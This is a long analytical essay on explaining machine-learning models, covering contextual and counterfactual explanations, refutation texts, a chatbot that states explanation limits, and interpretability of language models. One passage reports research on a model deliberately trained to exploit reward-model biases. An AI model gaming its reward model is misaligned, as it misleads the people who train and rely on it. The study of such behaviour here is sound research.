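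### Whether context prevented over-generalisation

The 22 statements were of three types. Some were about which information the model uses, and others were about how an input affected Marianne's price. The third type, which Bove and colleagues call "locality", was meant to test whether participants could distinguish effects on her price from general effects. But the paper reports only total scores, so even a clear improvement wouldn't have shown that people generalised less.

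*Designing and evaluating explanation user interfaces for complex Machine Learning systems*, Bove's doctoral thesis (2023), lists 20 statements, five of them about locality. Only one of the five is about whether an effect carries over to other people. It says Marianne thinks her information would certainly have the same impact on the price for everyone with similar information. This is a poor test, because the model treats people with identical information identically, so the right answer depends on how closely the other people's information matches hers. Another statement is about whether people with similar information would get the same price, and the other three are about changes to Marianne's own details.

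Some of the gain from context may have come from facts that people could read on the screen. For example, one statement was that the price depended on both drivers being women, and only the versions with context included the card about gender. Someone could use the card to judge this statement correctly and still believe that every effect on Marianne's price applied to all customers.

An earlier pilot is also inconclusive. Bove, Aigrain and colleagues (2021) described its results as encouraging in *Contextualising local explanations for non-expert users*. Bove's thesis breaks them down by type of question, but only 13 people provided usable answers. The biggest difference was on questions about the model itself, which people with context answered correctly 83% of the time, compared with 14% for people without it. The thesis's table and text are inconsistent about whether context improved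 answers to the "local explanation" questions. Those questions were about the customer being older or living in another city, so they didn't test whether people could generalise to other customers.

### Where a case lies in the training data

An explanation can also show how a person's values compare with those of everyone in the data. Attributions depend on the comparison group, so a chart of how many applicants have steady jobs would help A see why the job got its attribution score. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* recommends showing the data distribution alongside attributions, because an attribution doesn't show whether someone's values are typical.

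Showing each input in its own chart, with a mark at the person's value, can hide an unusual combination of ordinary values. Suppose again that half of applicants have high debt, but that 80% of those with high debt have steady jobs, compared with 20% of the others. Half of all applicants still have no steady job, so the two charts would look the same as in the original example, but the share of applicants with A's combination would fall from 25% to 10%. To show how typical A is, a presenter also has to count the applicants with A's combination.

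The distribution also doesn't show how the model uses those values. A reader could learn that half of applicants have high debt and still not know that high debt lowers the score only for those without a steady job.

There is more evidence that people want this information than that they understand it. Bove and colleagues describe an interface by Gomez and colleagues (2020) that marks where each of a person's values lies in the training data, but they found no evaluation showing that it helps. They also mention five fraud investigators who responded well to a dashboard that included distributions, and doctors who asked to see similar patients from the training data. None of these examples tests whether the additions change what people conclude.

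### Several counterfactuals instead of one

The evidence for showing several counterfactual explanations is better. In a second experiment, Bove told 109 people about an imaginary graphic designer whose loan application had failed. One group saw a single change that would have led to approval. Another saw several such changes, and a third also had tools for comparing them, including filters and ratings of how feasible each change was.

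All three groups judged seven statements that people could answer using only the single counterfactual. The group with one counterfactual got 4.16 right on average, the group with several got 5.14 (p = 0.003 for the difference), and the group with several and the comparison tools got 5.0 (p = 0.01). The tools didn't improve understanding. On a longer set of 14 statements, people with the tools got 9.66 right and people without them got 9.78.

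The extra examples therefore helped people understand an example that everyone had seen. Perhaps it is easier to see what a counterfactual is from several examples, just as a word's meaning can be clearer from two or three sample sentences than from one.

The longer set included a common misreading of counterfactuals, the statement that Swann could qualify only by shortening the loan to 26 months. But Bove designed this statement for people with several examples, so the results don't show whether people with one example made the mistake more often. Those with several could also see on the screen that there were other ways to qualify.

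Even several counterfactuals would not show A that another applicant with high debt has already been approved.

### Pairs of explanations that complement each other

*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* sets out a general method for choosing a second explanation. The presenter first lists what the original explanation shows and what it leaves open, and notes which gap readers are likely to fill wrongly. The second explanation should then meet four criteria:

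- **Novelty:** it adds information that the first one lacks.
- **Granularity:** it can give a broader or more detailed view. For instance, location may matter most for house prices overall, while size matters most for one particular house.
- **Non-redundancy:** it repeats little. Decision rules and counterfactuals make a poor pair because both describe which input values lead to an outcome.
- **Coherency:** it has enough in common with the first for readers to connect the two. A counterfactual and a global ranking of inputs fail this test, since one is about changing a single case and the other is about the model overall.

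The paper's example is a model that predicts heart attacks. An attribution shows that cholesterol contributed most to a patient's predicted risk, so the patient may believe lowering cholesterol alone would be enough. A counterfactual shows that lower blood pressure and more exercise together would change the prediction. Someone who saw only the counterfactual might think blood pressure and exercise mattered most, and the attribution corrects that.

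Three measures are meant to guide the choice. The "information richness" H(X) of an explanation X is the amount of intelligible information it conveys. Presenters can estimate it from features such as its length or the number of inputs it covers, and it should grow more and more slowly as the explanation gets longer and harder to take in. The "mutual information" I(X;Y) is the amount that X and Y have in common. The "information gain" from adding Y to X is whatever is left of Y:

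$$IG(Y,X)=H(Y)-I(X;Y)$$

A good second explanation has a high information gain and an overlap that is small but not zero.

The names come from information theory, but the paper gives no units or exact procedure for calculating the measures. One simple approach would be to count, for each explanation, how many of the four questions about an individual score it answers. A feature attribution answers two, a set of ICE curves answers the other two, and a counterfactual answers one of the two that ICE curves answer.

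| First explanation | Second explanation | H of the second | Overlap | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | ICE curves | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Feature attribution | Counterfactual | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ICE curves | Counterfactual | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The count correctly supports pairing an attribution with ICE curves if the reader wants to know what a change would do. But it gives an attribution and a counterfactual an overlap of zero, although the paper describes them as a good pair because both are about the same person and the same inputs. The overlap would have to include the shared person and inputs to reflect this. The count also doesn't account for the fact that a counterfactual, unlike an ICE curve, can change two inputs at once.

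A more basic problem is that the gain counts any new information, whether or not it addresses the likely misreading. A long description of the training data could have a higher gain than the single number A needs, the score with the debt cleared. The paper advises choosing a second explanation that fills the gap left by the first, but the formula doesn't measure whether it does. The formula is more useful as a reminder to avoid repetition than as a way to rank explanations.

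Pairs of explanations can also confuse people even when both are correct. If A sees "debt: −7.5" beside a counterfactual that adds 20 points for clearing the debt, one of the numbers will look like a mistake. One person in the credit interviews found it "very confusing" that a local and a global ranking differed. The presenter has to explain why the two explanations differ.

*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* proposes the method without testing it on readers. In the interviews by Xuan and colleagues, a dashboard of three complementary explanations didn't reliably correct people's existing misreadings. Their chatbot, which they tested on a larger group, combines complementary explanations with statements of scope.

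### The cost of more information

Each addition takes effort to read, and readers may not notice if it doesn't help them. In *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2026) asked 32 people to assess AI systems using explanations of the systems' training data. These explanations can include who collected the data and why, what it contains and what it is suitable for. Anik and Bunt compared a summary with a detailed version, and showing everything at once with revealing it on request.

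People who read the detailed version felt that they understood the system better and had learned more. They also trusted the system more and considered it fairer. They found the detailed version more mentally demanding, with a moderate average rating of 3.5 out of 7, but still preferred it to the summary. Revealing information on request made people feel they had learned more but didn't reliably reduce the mental effort.

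Anik and Bunt conclude from this that designers should embrace detail. They are more cautious in a second paper about the same experiment, *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (2026), where they warn that the detailed version may have led people to overestimate how well they understood the system. The experiment tried to measure actual understanding by checking the accuracy of people's comments on each system's strengths and weaknesses. But accuracy was hard to judge because people could draw different, equally defensible conclusions from the same information.

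The cautious interpretation is better for a presenter who is worried about misreading. Participants read some parts of the detailed version and skipped others, possibly choosing the parts that fitted their first impression. A reader who skips parts this way could miss the one sentence about the limits and still feel well informed. The summaries sometimes left people doubtful, which may be the right reaction when a summary doesn't contain enough information to judge the system.

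More information doesn't always please people. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a survey of the field, describes an experiment with 100 people in which longer explanations, repeated variables and a larger number of separate ideas slowed people down and made them less satisfied. The effect of adding information may therefore depend on what is added and how it is organised.

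Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, compared two ways of simplifying explanations made up of logical steps. Grouping details together improved understanding, while removing details reduced effort. A lender with 20 inputs could try grouping the five that describe past payments under one heading, but an applicant who sees only the group's total can't tell which of the five to change.

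### Choosing which context to show

It makes sense to identify what readers need to know and currently get wrong before choosing a display. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) recommends a pilot in which people do the task without explanations, so that the designer can then choose explanations that add what those people lack. In one set of experiments it re-analysed, people judged whether a text was positive or negative, and most explanations offered little that they couldn't already work out.

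A presenter who wants to prevent misreading also needs to try the explanation on its own, because some mistakes appear only once there is something to misread. Nobody expects to gain 7.5 points before seeing "debt: −7.5". The mistakes people make then suggest what to add. For the debt-and-job model, the additions could be quite small:

| What a reader wrongly concludes | Context that contradicts it |
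|---|---|
| "Clearing my debt would add 7.5 points." (A) | A's score with the debt cleared, which is 60 |
| "Debt was the only reason for my refusal." (A) | A's score with a steady job, which is also 60 |
| "This lender refuses everyone with high debt." (A) | An applicant with high debt and a steady job, who scores 60 |
| "Hardly anyone with high debt gets a loan here." (A) | The share of applicants with high debt whom the lender approves, which is half |
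| "My debt doesn't matter to this lender." (B) | B's score without the steady job, which is 40 |

The applicant in the third row doesn't have to be a real customer, since the lender can run the model on an invented one. Someone who believes that clearing a debt makes people better borrowers would find nothing in the table to correct that belief, so a scope statement still has to address it.

Few readers will make all of these mistakes, and showing everyone every correction would again give them too much to read. Anik and Bunt suggest checking whether an explanation shows readers at least one appropriate next step. By that test, the first two rows matter most to A, who has been refused and can act on either. An analyst reviewing the lender's policy would get more from the third and fourth. The presenter can then compare readers' answers with and without each addition, and remove any that makes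 no difference, even if readers say they like it.

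## Correcting a misreading when the reader asks a question

A presenter who adds context in advance has to guess what readers will misunderstand, but a reader's question gives better evidence. For example, someone who looks at an ICE curve and asks which factor mattered most may already believe that the curve shows the answer. In the later stages of the interviews about Alex's credit score, Xuan and colleagues tried two ways of correcting such beliefs, and neither worked reliably.

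### A dashboard and a simple chatbot

The nine interviewees had seen one explanation at a time. Xuan and colleagues then put Alex's feature attribution, counterfactual explanation and ICE curves together on a dashboard and asked the same four questions again. Together, the three explanations contained the answer to every question. Interviewees had to name the explanation they used for each answer, so the researchers could see whether they had switched to a suitable one.

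Interviewees tended to settle on the explanation they found most intuitive, use it for several questions, and turn to the others only for confirmation. One ranked the inputs by the shape of their ICE curves, and when the attribution chart seemed to match, took this as proof that the curves show importance. Another read an input's contribution off its curve and thought the counterfactual supported this reading because it didn't change that input. A third couldn't make sense of the attribution chart, so they ignored it and used the curves for everything.

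Agreement between the two charts is weak evidence that ranking inputs by steepness works, because the method can give the right order by coincidence, as it does in the debt-and-job model. A reader who compared the charts would become more confident in a method that fails for other models.

Next, each interviewee chose one explanation to examine further and asked a chatbot questions about the model. The chatbot used a language model to work out what the person wanted to know, and ordinary software then produced an explanation that answered it. Afterwards, Xuan and colleagues asked whether the explanation the person had chosen could answer each of the four questions.

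Some misreadings persisted after this too. One person who had chosen the counterfactual read about feature attribution and still thought the inputs in the counterfactual were the important ones. Another asked why ICE curves couldn't provide a ranking, and insisted on using them because they also showed the effect of changes. Both had received the right information, but the chatbot's replies didn't address the assumption behind their original reading.

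The paper describes these cases without counting how many interviewees kept each misreading, so it supports a claim of "not reliably" but nothing stronger. The interviewees had also just defended their first answers aloud, which may have made them reluctant to change their minds. People who see a dashboard before forming an opinion might use it better.

### What refutation texts add to the correct answer

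*Debunking myths in medical education* argues that correct knowledge alone doesn't change a mistaken belief, and that learners need to explore their own wrong ideas and contrast them with the right ones. Xuan and colleagues drew on research into refutation texts, which are one way of doing this.

A refutation text usually states a common mistake, makes clear that it is a mistake, and gives the correct information, often with reasons (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2024, *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions*). Schroeder and Kucera (2022) give an example about the peregrine falcon in *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning*. Many people think the bird is on the US list of endangered species. It isn't, because the last subspecies came off the list in 1999.

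According to one theory of why this works, people can't delete a belief from memory and can only add a better one that competes with it. A text that states the old belief beside the new one brings both to mind, so the reader can notice the conflict and may come to rely on the new belief. A text that gives only the correct facts may never bring the old belief to mind. That would explain how someone could read an accurate account of feature attribution and still think that a counterfactual shows importance.

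The evidence for refutation texts is fairly good, though the average benefit is modest. Danielson and colleagues combined 76 studies with 10,265 participants, most of which compared a refutation text with an ordinary text on the same scientific subject. Readers of refutation texts scored 0.37 standard deviations higher on accurate beliefs. If scores follow a bell curve, the average reader of a refutation text did better than about 64% of those who read the other text.

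Results varied a lot around that average. Danielson and colleagues estimated that the effect in a new study could be anywhere between −0.53 and 1.26. Schroeder and Kucera found a similar average of 0.41 across 44 comparisons, but it fell to 0.28 when they adjusted for studies that may be missing from the literature. The average in dissertations and theses was 0.11, which was not significantly different from zero. *Examining the impact of text style and epistemic beliefs on conceptual change* notes that some studies find no difference between refutation texts and ordinary ones.

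It's unclear whether any of this carries over to model explanations. The studies were mostly about scientific facts, and Danielson and colleagues excluded those involving dialogue with a teacher or computer tutor, so their average doesn't cover chatbots.

A refutation text can call a belief false, but an out-of-scope inference may be true. For example, a reader might conclude from A's equal attributions that debt and job matter equally overall. The correct reply is that the chart for A can't establish this, not that the conclusion is false. This is harder to accept than an explanation of why a belief is wrong, because the reader loses a reason for the belief without learning whether to keep it.

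A correction may work better if it also supplies the answer. Xuan and colleagues cite an experiment by Rich and others (2017) in which people revised misconceptions more successfully when they were given an explanation with the refutation than when they were only told they were wrong.

Danielson and colleagues found no sign that refuting a mistake commonly backfires by spreading it to people who had never thought of it, as some researchers have worried. Still, a printed scope statement that says "this is not the number of points you would gain" might suggest the misreading to any applicant who reads it. That small risk almost disappears when the same words answer someone who has just asked how many points they would gain, because that person already has the misreading in mind.

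### The Explanation Navigator, step by step

Xuan and colleagues rebuilt their chatbot around these ideas and called it the Explanation Navigator. It starts with one explanation on the screen and goes through up to four steps for each question. Suppose applicant A sees "debt: −7.5" on the attribution chart and types, "How many points would I gain if I cleared my debt?"

1. Identify what the reader wants to know. A wants the effect of a change, not debt's share of the current score.
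2. Check whether the explanation on the screen can answer that. The Navigator compares the question with its record for feature attributions, which don't predict the effect of a change, so A's question is out of scope.
3. Disclose the limit, with the reason for it.
4. Supply a complementary explanation that answers the question, and explain why it is suitable. Here, the software can run the model again without the high debt.

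A reply that followed these steps could read:

> Clearing your debt would raise your score from 40 to 60, a gain of 20 points. To find this, we have to score your application again without the high debt. The chart can't show it, because it only shows how the difference between your score and the average score is divided among your current details. Debt's share of that difference is 7.5 points.

The reply is structured like a refutation text. It states the reading that A seems to have in mind, explains why it is wrong, and gives the correct one. If A had asked how much debt contributed to the current score, the chart would have been enough to answer the question, and the Navigator would have skipped steps 3 and 4.

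In step 3, the Navigator gives only the limit that matters for the reader's question. Xuan and colleagues decided against listing every limit at the start, because readers would have to work out which ones were relevant. Step 4 uses the idea, from *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, of pairing explanations, but here the reader's question determines the second one. The original chart stays on the screen so the reader can compare it with the second explanation.

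A language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, interprets the questions and writes the replies. Ordinary code calculates the scores and draws the charts, which reduces the risk that the language model makes up a number. But it can still misunderstand a question. When Xuan and colleagues checked 100 of the 1,251 questions that people put to the Navigator, it had chosen a suitable tool for 83. With a sample of that size, the true rate is probably between three quarters and nine tenths.

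The paper doesn't report a similar check on the warnings, such as how often the Navigator described a limit wrongly or disclosed a limit to someone whose question the chart could have answered. A false warning could lead a reader to abandon a correct interpretation.

The scope check also depends on the quality of the record. Xuan and colleagues class adding up the effects from several ICE curves as a reading the curves support, and the record for ICE curves contains no warning against it. If A asked about making both changes, nothing in this record would flag the assumption that leads to the impossible score of 80.

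### A trial with 316 people

Xuan and colleagues tested the Navigator in their credit experiment with 316 people, which they report in the same preprint as the interviews. Most participants knew little about AI. Each person saw either feature attributions or ICE curves and belonged to one of three groups chosen at random:

- The explanation-only group had the chart and a brief note on what it communicates.
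- The scope-disclosure group also had a version of the Navigator that stopped after step 3, so it stated the limit but didn't supply another explanation.
- The full-Navigator group had all four steps.

With two kinds of explanation, that made six groups of 51 to 54 people. Everyone practised on two sample applicants, and people with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each. Everyone then saw the same kind of chart for two new applicants, this time without a chatbot, and answered five questions about each. They could always choose "cannot tell from this explanation", which was the correct answer to six of the ten questions.

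Removing the chatbot for the quiz is a strength of the design, because people could otherwise have looked up each answer without learning anything about the chart.

| Group | Attribution: correct on answerable questions | Attribution: recognised unanswerable questions | ICE curves: recognised unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 67.6% | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Scope disclosure | 79.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |
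| Full Navigator | 80.4% | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Both versions of the chatbot helped people recognise the explanation's limits, and the full Navigator helped significantly more than scope disclosure alone. Out of six unanswerable questions about ICE curves, the average person recognised one with the explanation only, two after scope disclosure, and between three and four after using the full Navigator. Even the most successful group missed about a third of them.

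People also got better at reading what the charts did show. With attributions, both chatbot groups scored higher than the explanation-only group on answerable questions, and the two chatbot groups did not differ significantly. With ICE curves, the full Navigator raised the score on answerable questions by 13.4 percentage points.

With attributions, people who had the chart and the disclosure rated the chart as less detailed than people who had only the chart, even though the charts were identical. The full Navigator brought the rating back up. With ICE curves, the ratings for detail didn't differ significantly. For both kinds of explanation, people found the full Navigator more useful than disclosure alone.

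The health experiment did not rule out that people look for gaps only when an explanation seems to lack detail. Users of the full Navigator recognised the most limits and still thought the attribution chart detailed enough, which counts against that idea. However, some may have been rating the extra explanations along with the chart.

### Figures that do not fit together

Some of the numbers in the preprint are inconsistent. Xuan and colleagues report separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions in the table, as well as an overall score across all ten questions. Four questions were answerable and six weren't, so the overall score should be 40% of the answerable score plus 60% of the unanswerable score. For feature attributions, the reported overall score matches this calculation in only one of the three groups.

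| Group | Reported overall score | Score calculated from the parts |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 49.3% | 44.3% |
| Scope disclosure | 61.5% | 61.5% |
| Full Navigator | 76.0% | 71.6% |

The paper's account of the scoring doesn't explain the difference. The two mismatched scores are both too high by four or five points, so the gap between those groups hardly changes, but the full Navigator's lead over scope disclosure shrinks from 14.5 points to about 10. The separate scores are safer to use because the paper discusses them in detail and they relate directly to whether people recognised the limits.

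For ICE curves, the overall scores of 40.1%, 49.2% and 72.0% imply that people answered about 76% of the answerable questions correctly with the explanation only, 72% after scope disclosure and 89% after the full Navigator. The gap between 76% and 89% matches the reported 13.4 points.

The 72% overall score for scope disclosure is harder to believe. It would put the full Navigator about 17 points ahead, a difference that the paper reports as not significant. Yet a smaller gap of 13.4 points was significant, with groups of nearly the same size. Either the score or the reported result of that comparison is probably wrong. If the 72% is right, disclosing the limits of ICE curves did not help people read what the curves do show.

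The main statistical table also seems to have a misplaced decimal point. It gives a test statistic of 29.40 and a p-value of 0.589 for the difference between the two kinds of explanation. A statistic of 29.40 would make the p-value tiny, whereas 0.294 would give almost exactly 0.589. None of these errors could account for a rise in recognition from 16.4% to 60.6%, but readers would need a corrected version of the paper to judge the smaller differences.

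### Could the chatbots have taught people to be cautious?

Someone could do well on the unanswerable questions without understanding anything. A person who asked the Navigator a dozen questions may have read half a dozen replies saying the chart couldn't answer. "Cannot tell" was usually the right choice in this quiz, and they might reasonably conclude that from the replies.

The answerable questions can test whether the chatbots only made people more cautious. Suppose they did, and people switched a fixed share of their definite answers to "cannot tell" regardless of the question. With attributions, recognition of the limits would have to rise from 28.7% to 65.7%. People gave definite answers to the other 71.3% of unanswerable questions, so they would need to switch about 52% of those answers. Switching the same share on answerable questions would make about half of their correct answers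 wrong, lowering the score from 67.6% to about 33%.

The score rose to 80.4%. By the same calculation, blanket caution would have lowered the score for scope disclosure to about 48%, but the actual score was 79.2%. With ICE curves and the full Navigator, blanket caution would have cut the score roughly in half, but it went up. Even the doubtful 72% for scope disclosure with ICE curves is well above the 60% that caution alone would produce. People must have learned something about which questions they can answer from the charts.

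Participants may still have learned something narrow. Xuan and colleagues based the boundaries in the Navigator's records on mistakes they had seen in the interviews, and most of the quiz repeated the question types from those interviews. Participants probably practised on similar questions too, since the chatbot suggested some. A person could do well by memorising that an attribution chart ranks the factors but doesn't show the effect of a change. This is useful to know, and the results for the two new applicants show that people could apply it to someone else's score. But those results don't show that they would notice an unsupported conclusion of a kind they hadn't met, such as that clearing a debt makes someone more likely to repay.

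The quiz also came straight after the practice. In *Knowledge transfer in the context of refutation texts*, reading a refutation text reduced interference from the old misconception when people read a related text soon afterwards, but after a longer gap they could no longer transfer what they had learned. Schroeder and Kucera, however, found that the benefit was no smaller in later tests, though only two of the comparisons waited more than a month. A loan applicant who gets a new chart next year will have to apply an old correction to new material, which is closer to the transfer experiments than to an ordinary memory test.

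### Which part of the help worked

The two chatbot groups differed from the explanation-only group in several ways. People with a chatbot took about 16 minutes over the whole study, compared with 10 for people without one. Everyone read that they would judge whether the chart gave enough information to answer the questions, but only the chatbot groups also read that their goal was to identify what the explanation "can or cannot provide" and saw sample questions about its limits.

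People might learn a good deal from spending six extra minutes looking for the limits of a chart, with or without a chatbot. The trial therefore can't show how much of the gain over the explanation-only groups came from the chatbot's replies.

The comparison between the two chatbots is much less confounded. Both groups had the same instructions and spent nearly the same time on the study, averaging 15.7 and 16.2 minutes. Yet the full Navigator raised recognition by a further 16 points for attributions and 26 for ICE curves. The complementary explanations are the most likely reason.

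This result is surprising because the extra explanations answered people's questions about the model, while the quiz measured whether they knew the limits of the original chart. Xuan and colleagues suggest that the contrast between the explanations helped. A reader who has seen an attribution chart beside an ICE curve knows what a ranking of factors looks like and can see that the curve isn't one. The interviewees had the same contrast on their dashboard but often missed it, perhaps because nobody had pointed it out.

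Two useful comparison groups are missing. One would have received complementary explanations without scope disclosure. Xuan and colleagues left it out because the simpler chatbot had already failed in the interviews, but they based that judgement on nine people, without a control group. If complementary explanations alone would have raised recognition as much, step 3 would be unnecessary.

Also, no group received a fixed written statement of the limits. The explanation-only groups' note described only the chart's purpose. A lender deciding whether to pay for a chatbot needs to know whether three printed sentences would work as well: "This chart doesn't show what would happen if you changed something. It doesn't show which factors matter for other people. To see the effect of a change, use the calculator below." Tešić and Hahn's note about correlation had some success without a conversation.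 A trial that gave one group these sentences, and as much time with the chart as the chatbot users had, would show whether the conversation matters.

The trial covered only two kinds of local explanation, so there is no direct evidence that the Navigator corrects misreadings of counterfactuals. Xuan and colleagues also note that they haven't tested it with experts, who may misunderstand the same charts in different ways.

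### Readers who do not ask

Across both chatbots, 77.5% of the questions people asked were outside the scope of the chart they were viewing. For attributions, these were most often about what the applicant should change, and for ICE curves, about which factors mattered most. This doesn't necessarily mean that any one chart leaves out three quarters of what people want to know about a credit score.

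The figure doesn't reflect unprompted behavior, because the instructions encouraged people to explore the limits and the chatbot offered ready-made questions for doing so. A language model classified the questions, and Xuan and colleagues treat the results as exploratory. The out-of-scope category is also broad. In the full-Navigator groups, 65.2% of these questions led to a complementary explanation, and the rest were mainly requests to explain a term or general questions about the AI system. A question about what "credit used" means, for example, doesn't show that the reader has misread anything.

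People also asked few questions beyond the required ten across the two sample applicants, averaging 11.4 with scope disclosure and 12.1 with the full Navigator. The trial therefore shows what happens when people question a chatbot about an explanation, but not whether they would do so without being required to.

The Navigator can correct a misreading only if the reader asks a question. If A sees "debt: −7.5", assumes that clearing the debt would add 7.5 points, and decides that it isn't worth the trouble, A has no reason to ask anything. A lender can't rely on a chat window to correct such readers, so it should still address the most damaging misreading beside the chart.

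A presenter can also invite the question. The lender could add a button under A's chart that reads "What would happen if I cleared my debt?", so that A doesn't have to think of it. Or the lender could first ask A, "What do you plan to change before you apply again?" If A answers that clearing the debt wouldn't add enough points, that reveals the misreading as clearly as a question would. A loan officer with access to the model could go through the same four steps without a chatbot.

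## Stating the limits of explanations of language models

The Explanation Navigator runs on a language model, a neural network that writes text by predicting one word, or part of a word, at a time. Language models need explaining too, but their answers don't depend on a short list of inputs such as debt and a steady job. Researchers have instead labelled parts of the network, traced how it computed a particular answer, and studied the reasons the model writes for its answers. Readers can over-generalise from all three kinds of explanation.

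### What a label covers

As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers that go with a recognisable topic, and call each such pattern a feature. Here, the word means something inside the network, not an input. To label a feature, they usually run a lot of text through the model, collect the passages where the feature is most active, and describe what those passages have in common. Someone who sees the label "song titles" may conclude that the feature responds to song titles in any text and to nothing else.

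Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that labeling a neuron from the sentences that most activate it in one dataset can be badly wrong. BERT is an early language model that represents a sentence as 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each number as a neuron. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In text from Wikipedia, they began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they were about people taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of something. Someone who saw only one of these lists could have given the neuron a convincing label that didn't fit the other two.

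Many other neurons behaved the same way, averaging 2.5 different patterns each across four collections of text. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the top-ten lists for neurons, compared with 14% of lists of random sentences. But they found one in 82% of the lists for random directions, which are arbitrary weighted sums of the 768 numbers. A clear pattern in the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a neuron stands for anything.

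Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the way BERT represents similar sentences with similar numbers. As a result, the sentences that score highest on almost any measure tend to be alike. Each dataset also covers only a narrow part of the language, so the top sentences change from one dataset to another. The researchers recommend testing a label on several datasets.

One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers now train a second network, commonly a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the activations as features that are easier to label. These features can still behave differently in new text. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, gives an example from a model deliberately trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during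 training. In ordinary documents, one feature was active almost only in passages about these biases. But when Lindsey and colleagues formatted 100 short questions and statements as conversations with an assistant, the feature was active in all 100, compared with one without that formatting.

The label wasn't exactly wrong. Lindsey and colleagues think the training had made the biases part of the assistant's character, and suppressing this and related features made one of the biased behaviours less common. But someone who knew only how the feature behaved in documents would not have expected to find it in a chat about soup. A scope statement should therefore name the kinds of text that researchers tested:

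> In documents, this feature was active almost only in passages about biases in reward models. In chats, it was active in all 100 examples we tried, whatever the subject.

A label can fail because the feature is active where the label doesn't fit or inactive where it does. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), which tested sparse autoencoders on images, warns that a low rate of false alarms on unfamiliar inputs doesn't guarantee that a feature detects its concept reliably. The presenter should give the rates of both errors.

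When no feature labelled with a topic is active, readers may also conclude that the model ignored that topic. In the image experiments, a simple classifier that read the original activations scored 0.998 out of 1 at recognising categories, while the best combination of autoencoder features scored 0.897. The classifier had the advantage of being trained on labelled examples, but the result still shows that information can be present in the model without appearing clearly in its features.

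### Whether labels help to predict behaviour

A label may describe a feature correctly without showing how the feature affects the answer. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether labels help predict how a model will respond when someone edits the prompt (the text a user enters).

In one example, Karvonen and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 3 model to explain a piece of code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", which doesn't change what the code does, Gemma got the range wrong in only 1 of 30.

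They collected many such edits, keeping some that changed how often a behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points and others that changed it by no more than 15. An AI agent then read each conversation and estimated the probability that the edit would matter. Other agents could also look up the labels of the 15 most active features at chosen points in the text. The labels didn't improve their predictions, and neither did two other tools that describe activations in words.

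The descriptions almost always covered both the topic of the edit and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. One tool's descriptions included an explicit causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. The agents had to guess whether a topic that was present had also affected the answer.

The readers in the experiment were AI agents, so it can't show how people would use the labels. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests, where researchers had planted an unusual behaviour for an agent to find. But if a label doesn't mention a cause, human readers can't tell from it whether the topic affected the answer either. A presenter could add, "This topic was present when the model answered, but we haven't tested whether it changed the answer."

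### Graphs of one computation

An attribution graph shows which features influenced which others as a model responded to one prompt. It differs from a feature attribution such as SHAP's. Lindsey and colleagues drew such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model. The model correctly completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and they wanted to know whether it had worked out that Dallas is in Texas or had memorised the answer.

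1. They built a replacement model that imitates the original but uses features people can label.
2. They adjusted the replacement to match the original on this prompt. Where the imitation was inaccurate, they added "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also copied the original's attention patterns, which determine how information moves from one part of the text to another.
3. They calculated how strongly each feature influenced the others, removed the weak connections, and grouped related features by hand under names such as "Texas".
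4. They tested the resulting diagram by changing those features in the original model.

The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a more direct one from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model output "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the Texas step mattered for this prompt.

The graph's error nodes and attention patterns belong to one prompt, so the graph can't show that the model always answers geography questions in two steps. It also can't show how the attention patterns arose, because the researchers copied them. For a multiple-choice question, the graph may lead back to the letter of the chosen option without showing how the model identified that option as correct.

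Lindsey and colleagues call their examples "existence proofs" that a mechanism operates in certain contexts, and don't guarantee that it operates elsewhere. They estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even then they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The researchers' best-known example is a rhyming poem. Before Claude wrote the second line of a couplet, features for "rabbit", the line's last word, were already active. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, so "Claude plans its rhymes" overstates the result. In the other poems, the model may not have planned, or the replacement model may have lacked the right features. A presenter who shows the rabbit graph should include the "about half" figure and both possible reasons for it.

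Readers also need to know how researchers chose an example. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a search that began with 1,000 graphs. A language model rated how interesting they were, and the researchers looked at ten and found two interesting enough to present. A reader who saw only those two wouldn't know how much searching it took to find them. The search also doesn't show how many of the 1,000 graphs were informative, because nobody read the other 990.

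A scope statement for the Dallas graph could read:

> For this prompt, part of the model's computation went from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and another part went more directly from Dallas to Austin. When we replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed to Sacramento. The graph omits weak connections and doesn't explain the model's attention. We haven't shown that the model answers other geography questions this way.

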